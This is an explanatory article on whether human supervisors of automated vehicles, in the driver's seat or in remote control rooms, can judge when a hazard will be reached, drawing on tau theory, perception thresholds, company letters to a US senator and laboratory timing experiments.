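# Human oversight of automated driving: can supervisors judge when a hazard will be reached?

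## Who supervises automated vehicles and what they must judge

Automated vehicles are cars, trucks and shuttles in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Nearly all of them still rely in some way on a supervisor, a person in the driver's seat or in a control room who can step in when the software gets something wrong. Suppose a supervisor is watching a vehicle travel at a constant 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stopped car 60 metres ahead. The vehicle will reach the car in 60 / 15 = 4.0 seconds. A supervisor who believes 5.0 seconds remain overestimates the time left, with a signed error of +1.0 second, or 25%.

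Two quantities describe the time left before a vehicle reaches a hazard. Time to contact is the number of seconds until two objects meet if both keep moving as they are now, which is the gap between them divided by the speed at which it closes. Arrival time is the number of seconds until a vehicle reaches a given point on the road. The two are the same when the hazard is a stopped car, so a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s towards a stopped car 60 m ahead has 4.0 seconds left by either measure. If the car ahead were moving away at 10 m/s, the gap would close at 5 m/s and the time to contact would be 12 seconds, but the vehicle would still reach the spot where the other car is now in 4.0 seconds.

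### Supervisors in or near the vehicle

SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, as Space Daily outlined in *Teleoperation steps in when an autonomous vehicle does not know*. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver as long as it stays within set conditions, such as a defined area, and a Level 5 vehicle needs none anywhere. Companies that run Level 4 services still employ people to help the vehicles. Ashurst, a law firm, calls human supervision dispensable from Level 4 upwards, but that is true only of supervision from the driver's seat.

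The Level 2 driver has the most to judge. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a Level 2 system. Despite its name, it needs constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report on the industry's remote staff. Level 2 drivers cannot count on a warning, because software that overlooks a stopped car gives no alert. They have to discover the failure by looking at the road.

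Under sections 1a and 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act (the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as amended), a Level 3 driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to respond. The vehicle has to signal the need to take over with "sufficient" time in reserve, but those sections do not specify how many seconds that is. This reserve is the driver's time budget, the time between the request and the vehicle reaching the hazard. The driver must still do some monitoring, because the law also requires them to take over without a request when obvious circumstances show that the automation is no longer working within its intended use.

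Safety operators are trained employees who sit in a test vehicle or robotaxi, watch it continuously and can stop it or take control. Their task resembles a Level 2 driver's, but they are paid and do it for a whole shift. Companies do not always put such employees inside the vehicle. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were driving with no safety monitor in the car. Futurism, citing the news site Electrek, wrote that Tesla appeared to have drivers watching from cars that followed the robotaxis. If so, those employees had to judge a robotaxi's distance to a hazard from a car behind the robotaxi.

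### Supervisors in a control room

Remote assistants advise a vehicle from another location, usually when it sends a request, but do not steer or brake it. Remote drivers steer and brake the vehicle over a data link, so they must watch continuously while driving.

Much of the public information about these jobs in the United States comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026, which his office published together. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks can offer only information or advice, and that a truck should remain safe even if nobody answers its request. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox gave similar accounts. Typically, the vehicle stops or slows, describes the situation and may propose a path. The assistant approves that path or suggests another, and the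 onboard software then checks whether it can carry out the suggestion safely.

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the country, has published the clearest staffing figures. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time on February 17, 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Not all 3,000 are moving at once, so the distance driven is perhaps a better guide. The fleet drives four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If the vehicles averaged 20 mph (an assumed figure), there would be 17 in motion for each assistant. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the 70 as "overseeing" the fleet, but Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told the senator that they do not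 passively monitor vehicles to spot when one needs help. They wait in a pool, answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. According to a commentary on the website Human Progress, a weak source, Chinese regulators long required one remote safety operator for about every three vehicles, a rule since loosened. One person could conceivably keep watch over three vehicles, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so over 17.

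These descriptions come from the companies themselves and differ slightly. Zoox's general counsel wrote that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", although its assistants become involved only when a vehicle sends a request. All seven companies declined to disclose how often their assistants step in. McNamara argued that the number of requests is not informative, because Waymo's vehicles resolve most requests before an assistant answers. That may be true, but without the number an outsider cannot work out how busy an assistant is when an urgent request comes in.

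Tesla lets its remote staff do more than the other companies do. Karen Steakley, its director of public policy, wrote that they may take direct control as a last resort, once the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph (4.5 m/s), a vehicle would need more than 13 seconds to cover the 60 metres in the opening example. Waymo has a much narrower tool, which lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped vehicle to move off a fast road at 2 mph. According to McNamara, nobody had used it outside training.

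Germany separates the two remote jobs by law. A 2021 amendment allows driverless vehicles in approved areas and gives each a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve manoeuvres and switch the automation off. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) sums the amendment up as no driver, no remote driving and technical supervision. The vehicle must be able to drive without permanent monitoring by the supervisor, and must bring itself to a safe stop if it reaches its limits or loses the radio link. The supervisor's duty to switch the automation off begins when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. Together, these clauses mean that the technical supervisor is not the fallback for the automation, although that is not the act's wording. However, if some other impairment leaves the vehicle unable to manage alone, it may ask the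 supervisor to specify a manoeuvre, again with "sufficient" time in reserve, and then carries the manoeuvre out itself.

A German remote driver, by contrast, is legally the driver. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) requires, among other things, training in what causes transmission delay and how to compensate for it. The rules took effect on December 1, 2025 and run for five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. Bird & Bird noted in *Germany* that the ordinance does not clearly adapt a driver's ordinary duties, such as putting out a warning triangle after a breakdown, to someone who is not in the vehicle.

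The Level 2 driver, the safety operator and the remote driver must watch continuously, while the Level 3 driver and the remote assistant mostly wait for a request.

### Four separate judgements

A supervisor who stops the vehicle in time has got several things right, and can get each of them wrong independently.

Supervisors must first judge whether there is a hazard. With a stopped car, for example, they have to notice that it is stopped and that it is in the vehicle's lane. A request from the vehicle helps, but the person who answers can still misread the scene. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

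Supervisors must also judge where the vehicle will meet the hazard. A stopped car will be met where it stands. When a cyclist is crossing from the side, the meeting point is still empty road, and the supervisor has to find it by projecting the paths of both the vehicle and the cyclist.

The supervisor must also judge when the vehicle will reach the hazard, and a mistake about place easily becomes a mistake about time. The supervisor in the opening example could wrongly estimate 5.0 seconds by taking the car to be 75 metres away when it is 60, or by taking the vehicle's speed to be 12 m/s when it is 15. The error is the same in both cases, so the estimate alone does not show whether the supervisor misjudged distance or speed.

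The last judgement is whether the automation will deal with the hazard itself. This may be the most awkward one, because a vehicle that is about to brake at first looks exactly like one that is not. A comfortable stop from 15 m/s, at a deceleration of 3 m/s², takes 37.5 metres, so a vehicle 60 metres from the stopped car can continue at full speed for another 1.5 seconds and still stop gently. A supervisor who waits that long to see whether it brakes has 2.5 seconds left before it would hit the car. Intervening earlier will often interrupt software that would have stopped the vehicle safely.

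### Late and early errors

Write T for the true time left and T′ for the supervisor's estimate of it. The signed error is

e = T′ − T.

A positive value means that the vehicle reaches the hazard sooner than the supervisor thinks. Because a person's error varies from one estimate to the next, researchers collect many estimates and report two figures. The mean signed error shows whether the person tends to estimate too late or too early. The variable error is the scatter of the estimates around the person's own average, usually given as a standard deviation. Suppose two supervisors judge the 4.0-second case repeatedly. One answers 5.0 seconds every time, which gives a mean signed error of +1.0 second and no variable error. The other averages exactly 4.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.0 second, so the mean signed error is zero, but individual estimates are often a second out in either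 direction. Training or a corrected display could in principle remove the first supervisor's error by subtracting 1.0 second, but no fixed correction would help the other.

Late and early errors also have different consequences. A supervisor who overestimates the time left acts late, which is harmless while there is time to spare but abruptly leads to a crash when there isn't. Underestimating the time left leads to early action, which causes a needless stop, a jolt for the passengers and some risk of being hit from behind, and prevents whatever the automation was about to do. Each of these effects is usually minor, but a supervisor who is habitually early will cause them repeatedly and may come under pressure to wait longer. A tendency to underestimate is safer up to a point, beyond which a supervisor may conclude that it is too late to brake when it isn't.

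### The condition for a successful intervention

An intervention succeeds only if the time left at the moment of decision is longer than everything that still has to happen:

T > R + D + M

Here R is the response time, from the decision to the movement of a pedal, wheel or button. It excludes the time spent noticing the hazard, which has already reduced T. D is the transmission delay, which is zero for someone in the vehicle. M is the manoeuvre time. For braking, M is how many seconds before arrival, calculated at unchanged speed, the braking has to begin. This is shorter than the time spent braking, because the vehicle takes longer to cover each metre as it slows. For a vehicle at speed v with deceleration a, M is v / 2a, or 1.0 second for hard braking of 7.5 m/s² from 15 m/s.

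For remote supervisors, D consists of the time the picture takes to reach the screen and the time the command takes to travel back. Both parts count if T is the time left in the scene on the screen. Waymo gives median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Motional told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its delay is 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant and 80 in the other direction, and May Mobility put its worst case at 500. The German ordinance expresses the delay as the distance a vehicle covers without control. At 15 m/s, a delay of 250 milliseconds corresponds to 3.75 metres.

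Suppose the supervisor knows R, D and M, and acts when the estimated time left has fallen to their sum plus a safety margin k. If the estimate has a signed error e, the true time left at that moment is R + D + M + k − e, so the intervention succeeds only if k is larger than e. A supervisor who is always one second late needs a margin of just over one second. A supervisor who is right on average, but whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one second, needs about two seconds, half of the total time available, to be safe in 98% of cases.

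Waymo's assistants could not reliably meet this condition with 4.0 seconds left, since by McNamara's account the average wait for their advice is "a matter of seconds". He wrote that requests to them are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. The software is responsible for that, and no remote employee at Waymo watches for cases where it fails without signaling it.

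## How people can work out when something will be reached

The 4.0 seconds in the opening example came from dividing a known distance by a known speed. A supervisor looking at the road doesn't have either figure and only sees the image of the stopped car grow as the vehicle approaches. This growth, called looming, contains enough information to work out the time left.

### Tau

Suppose an object of width S lies straight ahead at distance D, and the vehicle closes on it at speed v. If the object is narrow compared with its distance, it fills an angle at the viewer's eye of about

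θ = S / D

measured in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). The distance shrinks by v metres every second, so the angle grows at a rate of

dθ/dt = Sv / D².

When the angle is divided by its growth rate, the width cancels out:

τ = θ / (dθ/dt) = D / v.

Psychologists use the name tau for an object's visual angle divided by the rate at which that angle grows, which equals the time to contact. For a stopped car 1.8 metres wide, 60 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, the angle is 1.8 / 60 = 0.03 radians. It grows at 1.8 × 15 / 60² = 0.0075 radians per second, so the time to contact is 0.03 / 0.0075 = 4.0 seconds. The viewer doesn't need to know the car's width, its distance or the vehicle's speed. Horn and Fang's *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface* uses the same ratio as the starting point for software that calculates time to contact from video. A single camera, even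 an uncalibrated one, can recover the ratio of distance to speed, but it needs further information to recover either one.

According to Visual Expert's *Rear End Collisions*, a consultant's web page, the astronomer Fred Hoyle noted the relation in his 1957 novel *The Black Cloud*. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee based a theory of braking on it. He argued that time to contact is the simplest visual information sufficient to control braking, and that drivers could probably pick it up more easily than distance or speed.

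Tau gives the time until an object reaches the eye or camera that sees it, but a supervisor needs to know when it will reach the front of the supervised car. If the observer is farther back, tau dangerously overestimates the time left. At 15 m/s, the overestimate is only 0.13 seconds for a driver sitting two metres behind the front bumper, but it is 2.0 seconds for an employee in a car following 30 metres behind a robotaxi, as Tesla employees may have done in Austin.

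### When looming becomes noticeable

The growth rate falls with the square of the distance. At 120 metres, the image of the same stopped car grows at only 0.0019 radians per second, about a tenth of a degree. Such slow growth is also hard for cameras to measure. In Horn and Fang's example, an image 100 pixels wide with 100 video frames left before contact grows by one pixel per frame. Software has to measure the image's size to better than a tenth of a pixel to estimate the time to contact to within 10%.

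Researchers often put the human threshold at about 0.003 radians per second. The figure comes from *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Mortimer, 1996), in which four groups of people rated the relative speed of their own vehicle and the one ahead. They could do so only when the angular size of the vehicle ahead changed faster than that. The figure is therefore a threshold for rating closing speed, and may differ from the threshold for noticing that a gap is closing.

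Setting Sv / D² equal to 0.003 gives a distance of √(1.8 × 15 / 0.003), or about 95 metres, so the stopped car's growth becomes noticeable 6.3 seconds before contact. Eclipse's *Tau Theory*, the documentation of a driver model, gives the same limit as a time, √(S / (v × threshold)). The time is shorter for narrower objects and higher speeds. At 15 m/s it is 3.3 seconds for a pedestrian half a metre wide, and at 30 m/s it is 4.5 seconds for the car. Lee (1972) concluded in *Theory of visual information available for vehicle control* that a high threshold, a high closing speed and hard braking by the vehicle ahead all raise the danger of a collision, and that drivers basically need a signal telling them to brake.

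Levulis (2016) gives a range of 0.003 to 0.006 for the threshold, and the upper value would reduce the 95 metres to 67. Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer (2014) acknowledge in *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity* that studies reconstructing crashes have suggested a threshold about ten times higher. A driver would then notice the closing speed only 30 metres from the stopped car. That leaves 2.0 seconds, of which hard braking takes up 1.0 second. Mortimer and colleagues defend the lower value as the true limit of perception. They may be right, but people in experiments know they are there to judge closing speed. A supervisor several hours into a quiet shift is probably more like the drivers in the crashes.

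People may have no fixed threshold for detecting that a vehicle is getting closer. Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, showed 22 people a picture of the back of a car, sized as if it were 20 or 40 metres away, and asked them to press a key as soon as it came closer. People responded at a lower growth rate when the image grew slowly than when it grew quickly. Markkula and colleagues suggest that the brain adds up the growth over time, along with some noise, and responds when the total reaches a limit, so a slow change seen for long enough can trigger the same response as a fast one seen briefly. This model fitted the response times better than a noisy fixed threshold for all but one participant. A fixed threshold can misplace the moment of detection by several seconds, so the 95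 metres is only a rough guide. However, the participants were staring at the car, and it approached in five trials out of six. The task is harder in a moving vehicle. Gould, in *Perceptual Errors in Judging the Approach of Motor Vehicles*, found in simulations that people's own motion makes another vehicle's approach more difficult to detect.

When a car ahead is too far away for looming to be noticeable, a supervisor can still estimate its distance from the size of its image. Someone who knows roughly how wide cars are can place a car whose image is 0.015 radians wide at about 120 metres. At a speedometer reading of 15 m/s, the time to contact is 8.0 seconds if the car is stopped, but 24 seconds if it is travelling in the same direction at 10 m/s. The image grows too slowly in either case for looming to reveal whether the car is moving, so the supervisor has to judge this from brake lights,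 hazard lights, a queue further ahead, or the car's position relative to signs and kerbs.

People seem to treat the absence of looming as a sign of safety. In a study of 60 drivers over more than 6,500 miles, published by NHTSA, the American road safety agency, drivers following another car tended to look away when its image was not visibly growing, regardless of the distance. According to the study's report, this is reasonable provided the car ahead does not brake suddenly. It is less reasonable when the car ahead is stopped 120 metres away, because its image does not visibly grow even though the driver is approaching it.

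### Rival accounts of the estimate

People may not use tau, even though it is available to them. If they do, their estimates should be right on average for objects of any size that approach head-on at a steady speed. They should make errors when the object's speed is changing, when the contact will happen somewhere other than at the eye, or when the object's image grows too slowly to see.

People may instead estimate the distance and the speed, then divide the distance by the speed. An error in either estimate then causes an error in the estimated time, as in the opening example.

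Smeets, Brenner and colleagues (1996) separated the two accounts in *Is judging time-to-contact based on 'tau'?*. Twelve people watched two squares move towards a bar from opposite sides of a screen and adjusted one of them until both seemed due to arrive at the same moment. In some trials the background drifted sideways, which changed the squares' apparent speed but not their apparent distance from the bar. On a scale from 0 (the change in apparent speed had no effect on the timing) to 1 (it had its full effect), the average was 0.80. Tau predicts 0 and division predicts 1, so the result clearly favours division. The result applies only to sideways movement, because a drifting background barely changes how fast an object seems to approach the viewer and so cannot be used to test a head-on approach.

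People may use a cruder method, relying on a single feature of the image that usually goes along with an early arrival. Kerzel, Hecht and Kim (1999), in *Image Velocity, Not Tau, Explains Arrival-Time Judgments From Global Optical Flow*, argued that judgements of when an object will pass the viewer depend on how fast its image moves. Image size is another such feature. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stopped motorcycle, 0.8 metres wide and 45 metres ahead, and a stopped truck in the next lane, 2.5 metres wide and 75 metres ahead. The vehicle will reach the motorcycle in 3 seconds and the truck in 5, but the truck's image is nearly twice as wide. A supervisor relying on image size would expect the vehicle to reach the truck first.

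*Effects of Size on Collision Perception and Implications for Perceptual Theory* describes experiments in which participants reported that a large, distant object would hit them before a small, near one that was due first. Researchers call this the size-arrival effect. It predicts that people will expect motorcycles, cyclists and children later than they actually arrive, and trucks earlier. *Motorcycle accident risk could be inflated by a time to arrival illusion* (2005) reports that drivers expected motorcycles to arrive later than cars, even when both were close enough for tau to be usable. Failure to see the vehicle's image growing therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

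The effect is also hard to reconcile with the division account. Petzoldt (2016) noted convincing evidence that large objects such as trains look slower than they are. If people divided distance by a speed that is too low, they should expect large objects to arrive later, but in most experiments they expect larger objects to arrive earlier. The account can hold only if large objects also look much nearer than they are.

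Many researchers now assume that people combine several cues. Tresilian (1995), in *Perceptual and cognitive processes in time-to-contact estimation*, called the original tau hypothesis untenable and replaced it with a version in which several sources, some from senses other than vision, contribute to one estimate. *Interceptive timing* adds that knowing an object's size changes when people act, which would not happen if they used tau alone. Models of this process usually give each cue a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its estimates. If the estimate from tau is 4.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate from image size is 5.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.0, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the combined estimate is 4.2 seconds. A misleading cue therefore shifts the estimate but does not determine it, and shifts it most when the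 better cues are hard to see.

DeLucia still describes the tau hypothesis as the dominant theory, although the review *Visually timed action* (1999) had judged the evidence against it conclusive. The combination account fits the findings best, but partly because the weights it gives to each cue can be adjusted to fit almost any result. It can be properly tested only when researchers measure the reliability of each cue separately and predict the weights in advance.

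### Objects out of sight

A safety operator may lose sight of a cyclist who rides behind a parked van, or of the whole road while looking down at a tablet. The operator must then judge when a hazard will be reached without seeing it. Vagnetti, Vicovaro and colleagues (2024), in *Atypical Time to Contact Estimation in Young Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, describe two ways people might do this. They may imagine the cyclist continuing to move behind the van. Or, just before the cyclist disappears, they may estimate the time left and then count it down, which researchers call clocking.

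Suppose the cyclist rides at 5 m/s and the van hides 10 metres of the route, so that the cyclist reappears after 2.0 seconds. Someone who mentally tracks the cyclist at 4 m/s will expect the cyclist to reappear 0.5 seconds too late, or 1.0 second too late if the van hides 20 metres. Someone who counts down keeps any error in their starting estimate and adds the error of their internal clock. Unlike counting, tracking also provides a position at every moment, but neither method reveals whether the cyclist has stopped behind the van.

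Keeping time this way also seems to take attention. In *Delayed inhibition of an anticipatory action during motion extrapolation* (Marinovic, Reid and colleagues, 2010), eight people pressed with a finger at the moment a moving object reached a target, but had to hold back if a stop sign appeared. They needed about 176 milliseconds' notice to hold back when they could see the object throughout, and about 235 when it was hidden for the last half second. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a supervisor who is timing something out of sight will be slower to change plan.

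Tresilian thought that this kind of timing differs in principle from catching or hitting a ball. He argued that fast actions rely on a direct route from vision to movement, while prediction-motion tasks, in which participants press a button when a hidden object should have arrived, involve slower, more deliberate processing. Part of his evidence was a patient who could not say how large an object was or which way it was turned, but grasped it normally. If Tresilian is right, a tennis player's timing is weak evidence of how well a supervisor can judge when to press a stop button. Braking falls somewhere in between, and he noted that researchers had done little work on the timing of such slower actions.

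### The drift towards recent intervals

Estimates of time also depend on the intervals a person has recently experienced. People tend to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones, so their estimates move closer to the recent average. Karl von Vierordt described a pattern like this in 1868.

Bollini, Campus and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal context shapes multicue integration in auditory time-to-contact judgments*, found it in judgements of moving sounds. Fifteen listeners heard a sound travel along a row of loudspeakers and stop partway, and pressed a button when it should have reached the end. In one session the true times ran from 1 to 2 seconds, and in the other from 3 to 6. Within each session, the estimates shifted towards the middle of the range. Bollini and colleagues explain this by treating the recent average as one more cue:

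T′ = wT + (1 − w)m

where m is the average the person has come to expect. The weight w is larger when the sensory evidence is precise, and smaller when recent intervals have all been alike.

If a supervisor is used to having 8 seconds, give or take 2, and can judge the present case with a standard deviation of 1 second, then w is 0.8 and a true 4.0 seconds becomes an estimate of 4.8. If fog or a poor picture doubles the standard deviation to 2 seconds, w falls to 0.5 and the estimate rises to 6.0. The drift would therefore make supervisors late in the rare, urgent cases that matter most. How much it affects them is uncertain, because the listeners judged one sound after another for a whole session, and some researchers attribute Vierordt's pattern to unnatural experimental procedures.

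### Changing speed

Both tau and simple division give a first-order estimate, which uses the present distance and speed and ignores acceleration. Suppose a vehicle is 50 metres from a hazard, travelling at 10 m/s and gaining 2 m/s every second. The first-order estimate is 50 / 10 = 5.0 seconds. The true time t satisfies

10t + ½ × 2 × t² = 50

which gives 3.7 seconds. The signed error is +1.3 seconds, so the supervisor would act late.

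When the vehicle is braking, the error changes sign. At a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², the vehicle reaches the hazard after 6.9 seconds, so the same estimate of 5.0 seconds has a signed error of −1.9 seconds. At 2 m/s², it stops after 25 metres, before reaching the hazard. A supervisor relying on first-order estimates will therefore tend to interrupt automation that is already braking, and to intervene too late when it wrongly speeds up.

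Smeets and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which people timed their actions to an accelerating object by its tau rather than by the true time left. However, Lacquaniti and Maioli, whose work Tresilian discusses, dropped balls into people's hands and found that most of the muscles they recorded tensed about 100 milliseconds before contact, whether the ball fell 0.4 metres or 1.2. If people had used a first-order estimate, which ignores acceleration, the timing would have depended on the height. Tresilian replied that people have seen so many short falls that they may know how long each takes. This explanation gives little reason to expect supervisors to time hazards as well, because a vehicle's acceleration is much less predictable than gravity.

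Tau doesn't account for acceleration, but supervisors can partly make up for this by watching how it changes. At constant speed, tau falls by one second every second. If the vehicle is braking just hard enough to stop at the hazard, it falls by only half a second every second. In the opening example, the deceleration needed is 15² / (2 × 60), or about 1.9 m/s². After one second of such braking, the vehicle is 45.9 metres away and travelling at 13.1 m/s, so tau is 3.5 seconds, compared with 3.0 without braking. In principle, supervisors can use this difference to judge whether the automation is dealing with the hazard, but only if they can see a difference of half a second within one second.

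### Where the vehicle and the hazard will meet

Knowing when a vehicle will reach a moving hazard is not enough to know where it will reach it. Suppose a vehicle at 20 m/s is 50 metres behind a truck doing 10 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s, so the vehicle reaches the truck after 5 seconds, having travelled 100 metres. Someone who thinks the truck is stationary will expect to reach it after 2.5 seconds and 50 metres, which leads to early braking. The reverse error is worse, because someone who thinks a stationary truck is moving at 10 m/s believes there are 5 seconds left when there are 2.5.

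Tau would give the correct time in both cases, because the image grows according to the closing speed. The supervisor still has to multiply that time by the vehicle's own speed to find the place.

When a pedestrian is crossing, a supervisor has to compare two arrival times. If the vehicle is 40 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s, it will arrive in 4.0 seconds. The pedestrian is walking at 1.5 m/s and is 4.5 metres from the edge of the vehicle's path, and the path is 1.8 metres wide. The pedestrian steps into the path after 3.0 seconds and leaves it after 4.2, so the vehicle will hit them unless one of the two changes speed. A supervisor who thinks the vehicle needs 4.5 seconds will expect the pedestrian to be clear with 0.3 seconds to spare. Overestimating the walking speed as 1.8 m/s leads to the same mistake. If each arrival estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5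 seconds and the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds.

The two estimates may also rest on different information. The pedestrian mostly moves sideways across the view, closing a visible gap, while the crossing point comes towards the viewer. Calabro, Beardsley and Vaina (2011), in *Different motion cues are used to estimate time-to-arrival for frontoparallel and looming*, concluded that people use different motion cues for the two kinds of movement, so someone who estimates one well may not estimate the other well.

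### Why a map view offers no looming

A map view shows the road from above at a fixed scale, so the symbol for a stopped car stays the same size however close the vehicle gets. The symbol does not loom, and a viewer cannot get tau from it. If every car has the same symbol, image size gives no information about distance either.

The gap between the symbols can still be seen shrinking on a map. At a scale of two pixels per metre, a gap of 60 metres is 120 pixels long, and it closes at 30 pixels per second when the vehicle travels at 15 m/s. Dividing the length by the closing speed again gives 4.0 seconds, and the result is the same at any scale. In their work on vision aids for pilots, Padfield, Lee and Bradley extended tau to the closure of any kind of gap, which would include this one. A map also makes the meeting place easier to see, because it shows both paths without perspective.

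But a supervisor reading a map is judging movement across a screen. Smeets and colleagues found that people doing this kind of task rely on apparent speed, which a moving background distorts. Some maps keep the vehicle's symbol still and scroll the road beneath it. In the example of the truck doing 10 m/s, the truck's symbol would move down the screen towards the vehicle's while the road moved down twice as fast. If the distortion works there as it did with the squares, the truck will seem to approach more slowly than it does, and the supervisor will overestimate the time left.

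## Laboratory experiments on arrival-time estimates

Most measurements of arrival-time estimates come from experiments in which people watch something approach on a screen or in a headset and press a button when they think it has arrived. A typical experiment has 15 to 40 participants, many of them students.

### The prediction-motion task

*Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration* (Wessels, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) used a standard version of the task. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and stood at the kerb of a simulated street in Berlin. A car approached from the left for 3.5 seconds and then disappeared. Participants imagined it continuing as before and pressed a button when they thought it would arrive. The estimate is the time from the disappearance to the button press. If the car disappears 4.0 seconds before it would arrive and the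 participant presses the button 3.2 seconds later, the signed error is −0.8 seconds and the ratio of estimated to true time is 0.8.

Researchers hide the car before it arrives so that participants must rely on what they knew when it disappeared, rather than wait to see it arrive. They also vary the speed and the distance so that participants can't work out the answer from a single feature. For example, Wessels and colleagues included a fast car at a steady speed, because otherwise only the accelerating cars would have started far away.

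The task isolates the judgement of when an object will arrive. Participants know which object matters, where it will arrive and that nothing will stop it. They can also prepare the button press, so the estimate includes little of the response time that a supervisor needs.

However, participants have to keep track of time while the object is hidden, and any timing error becomes part of the result. A supervisor who decides to brake with three seconds left does not have to count those seconds down. The task may therefore exaggerate how much a supervisor's estimates vary.

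### Early presses and the length of the interval

In the early experiments, most people underestimated arrival times and pressed too soon. *Exploring the link between time to collision* (2001) lists large underestimates in several settings. Schiff and Detwiler (1979) simulated objects approaching a stationary viewer. McLeod and Ross (1983) simulated the view of someone moving towards a stationary object, which is closer to a supervisor's situation. Cavallo and Laurent (1988) found the same error in people sitting in a moving car. *Judgements time collision and time coincidence*, which used video filmed from a moving vehicle, also reports that viewers generally underestimated the arrival time at a target ahead.

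The error in arrival-time estimates depends on how much time is left. In *Audiovisual estimation of Time-to-contact*, Leblond, Baurès and colleagues (2026) showed 20 students a ball approaching along a corridor. The ball was visible for two seconds and then disappeared between 0.75 and 3.0 seconds before arrival. When it moved silently at a steady speed, the mean signed error was −0.19 seconds, and the signed error fell by 0.28 seconds for each extra second of true time. These figures imply that participants judged arrival slightly late when 0.75 seconds remained, with an estimate of about 0.87 seconds (a ratio of estimated to true time of 1.2). When 3.0 seconds remained, the implied estimate was about 2.5 seconds (a ratio of 0.83), which is half a second early.

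Researchers disagree about where late estimates turn into early ones. Leblond and colleagues mention that the change may come at around one second or may depend on the range of intervals in the experiment. The listening experiment by Bollini and colleagues supports the second possibility, at least for sound. In the session with true times of 1 to 2 seconds, the line fitted to the estimates implies that listeners judged 2.0 seconds to be about 0.4 seconds too short. In the session with times of 3 to 6 seconds, they judged 3.0 seconds to be about 0.4 seconds too long. If the change always came at one second, they would have underestimated both.

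A display therefore could not correct supervisors' estimates by assuming a constant ratio of 0.83, because a supervisor used to longer intervals than Leblond's students might well overestimate 3.0 seconds.

### Steady speed

Wessels and colleagues found smaller errors than the early experiments did. Their 20 participants wore a headset and judged cars travelling at a steady 28 or 64 km/h (7.8 or 17.8 m/s), 1 to 5 seconds from arrival. Before any feedback, the average estimates were close to the true times at both speeds. The clearest error was a small underestimate for the slower car when 4 or 5 seconds remained. The headset showed a life-sized street with depth, which may explain why these participants did better than people watching film, although no experiment in this section compared headsets with film.

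Even when objects move at a steady speed, people tend to expect a faster one to arrive later than a slower one with the same time left. *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired* (Hecht, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments in which simulated objects approached at 4 or 5 m/s and were hidden 0.8 to 1.5 seconds before contact. In the first, estimates were on average 0.01 seconds too late at the lower speed and 0.13 seconds too late at the higher. In the second, they were 0.10 seconds too early at the lower speed and 0.08 seconds too late at the higher. Raising the speed by a quarter thus lengthened the estimates by more than a tenth of the time left.

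Terwilliger, Toyoda and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories*, found a similar pattern in an online test in which 66 people judged when a vehicle would reach a white line across a road. Participants expected a vehicle travelling at 30 mph to arrive later than it did, and a distant vehicle travelling at 5 mph to arrive earlier. The researchers also analysed video from cars around Boston and found that pedestrians left less time to spare when stepping in front of vehicles travelling at 20 to 30 mph than at 10 to 20 mph.

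Hiding the object does not seem to be why speed affects arrival-time estimates. *Time-to-Collision Estimation in a Simulated Driving Task* describes three experiments with video filmed from inside a car as it approached a stationary target. Speed had the greatest influence on the estimates in all three, including the one in which the film kept running until the car arrived. A more likely cause is that people rely partly on distance or image size. With 4.0 seconds left, a stopped car is 60 metres from a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s but 120 metres from one travelling at 30 m/s, so its image is half as wide from the faster vehicle. Someone relying on either cue would expect the faster vehicle to arrive later.

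### Accelerating vehicles

The errors are much larger when a vehicle is speeding up. In the experiment by Wessels and colleagues, the accelerating car started at 10 km/h. After one second it began to gain 2.0 m/s every second, and it disappeared at 28 km/h. Anyone who ignored the acceleration would make a first-order estimate, which is too long by

e = aT² / 2v

where a is the acceleration, T the true time left and v the speed when the car disappears. For this car the error is 0.13 seconds when 1.0 second remains, 1.2 seconds when 3.0 remain and 3.2 seconds when 5.0 remain. It grows with the square of the time left.

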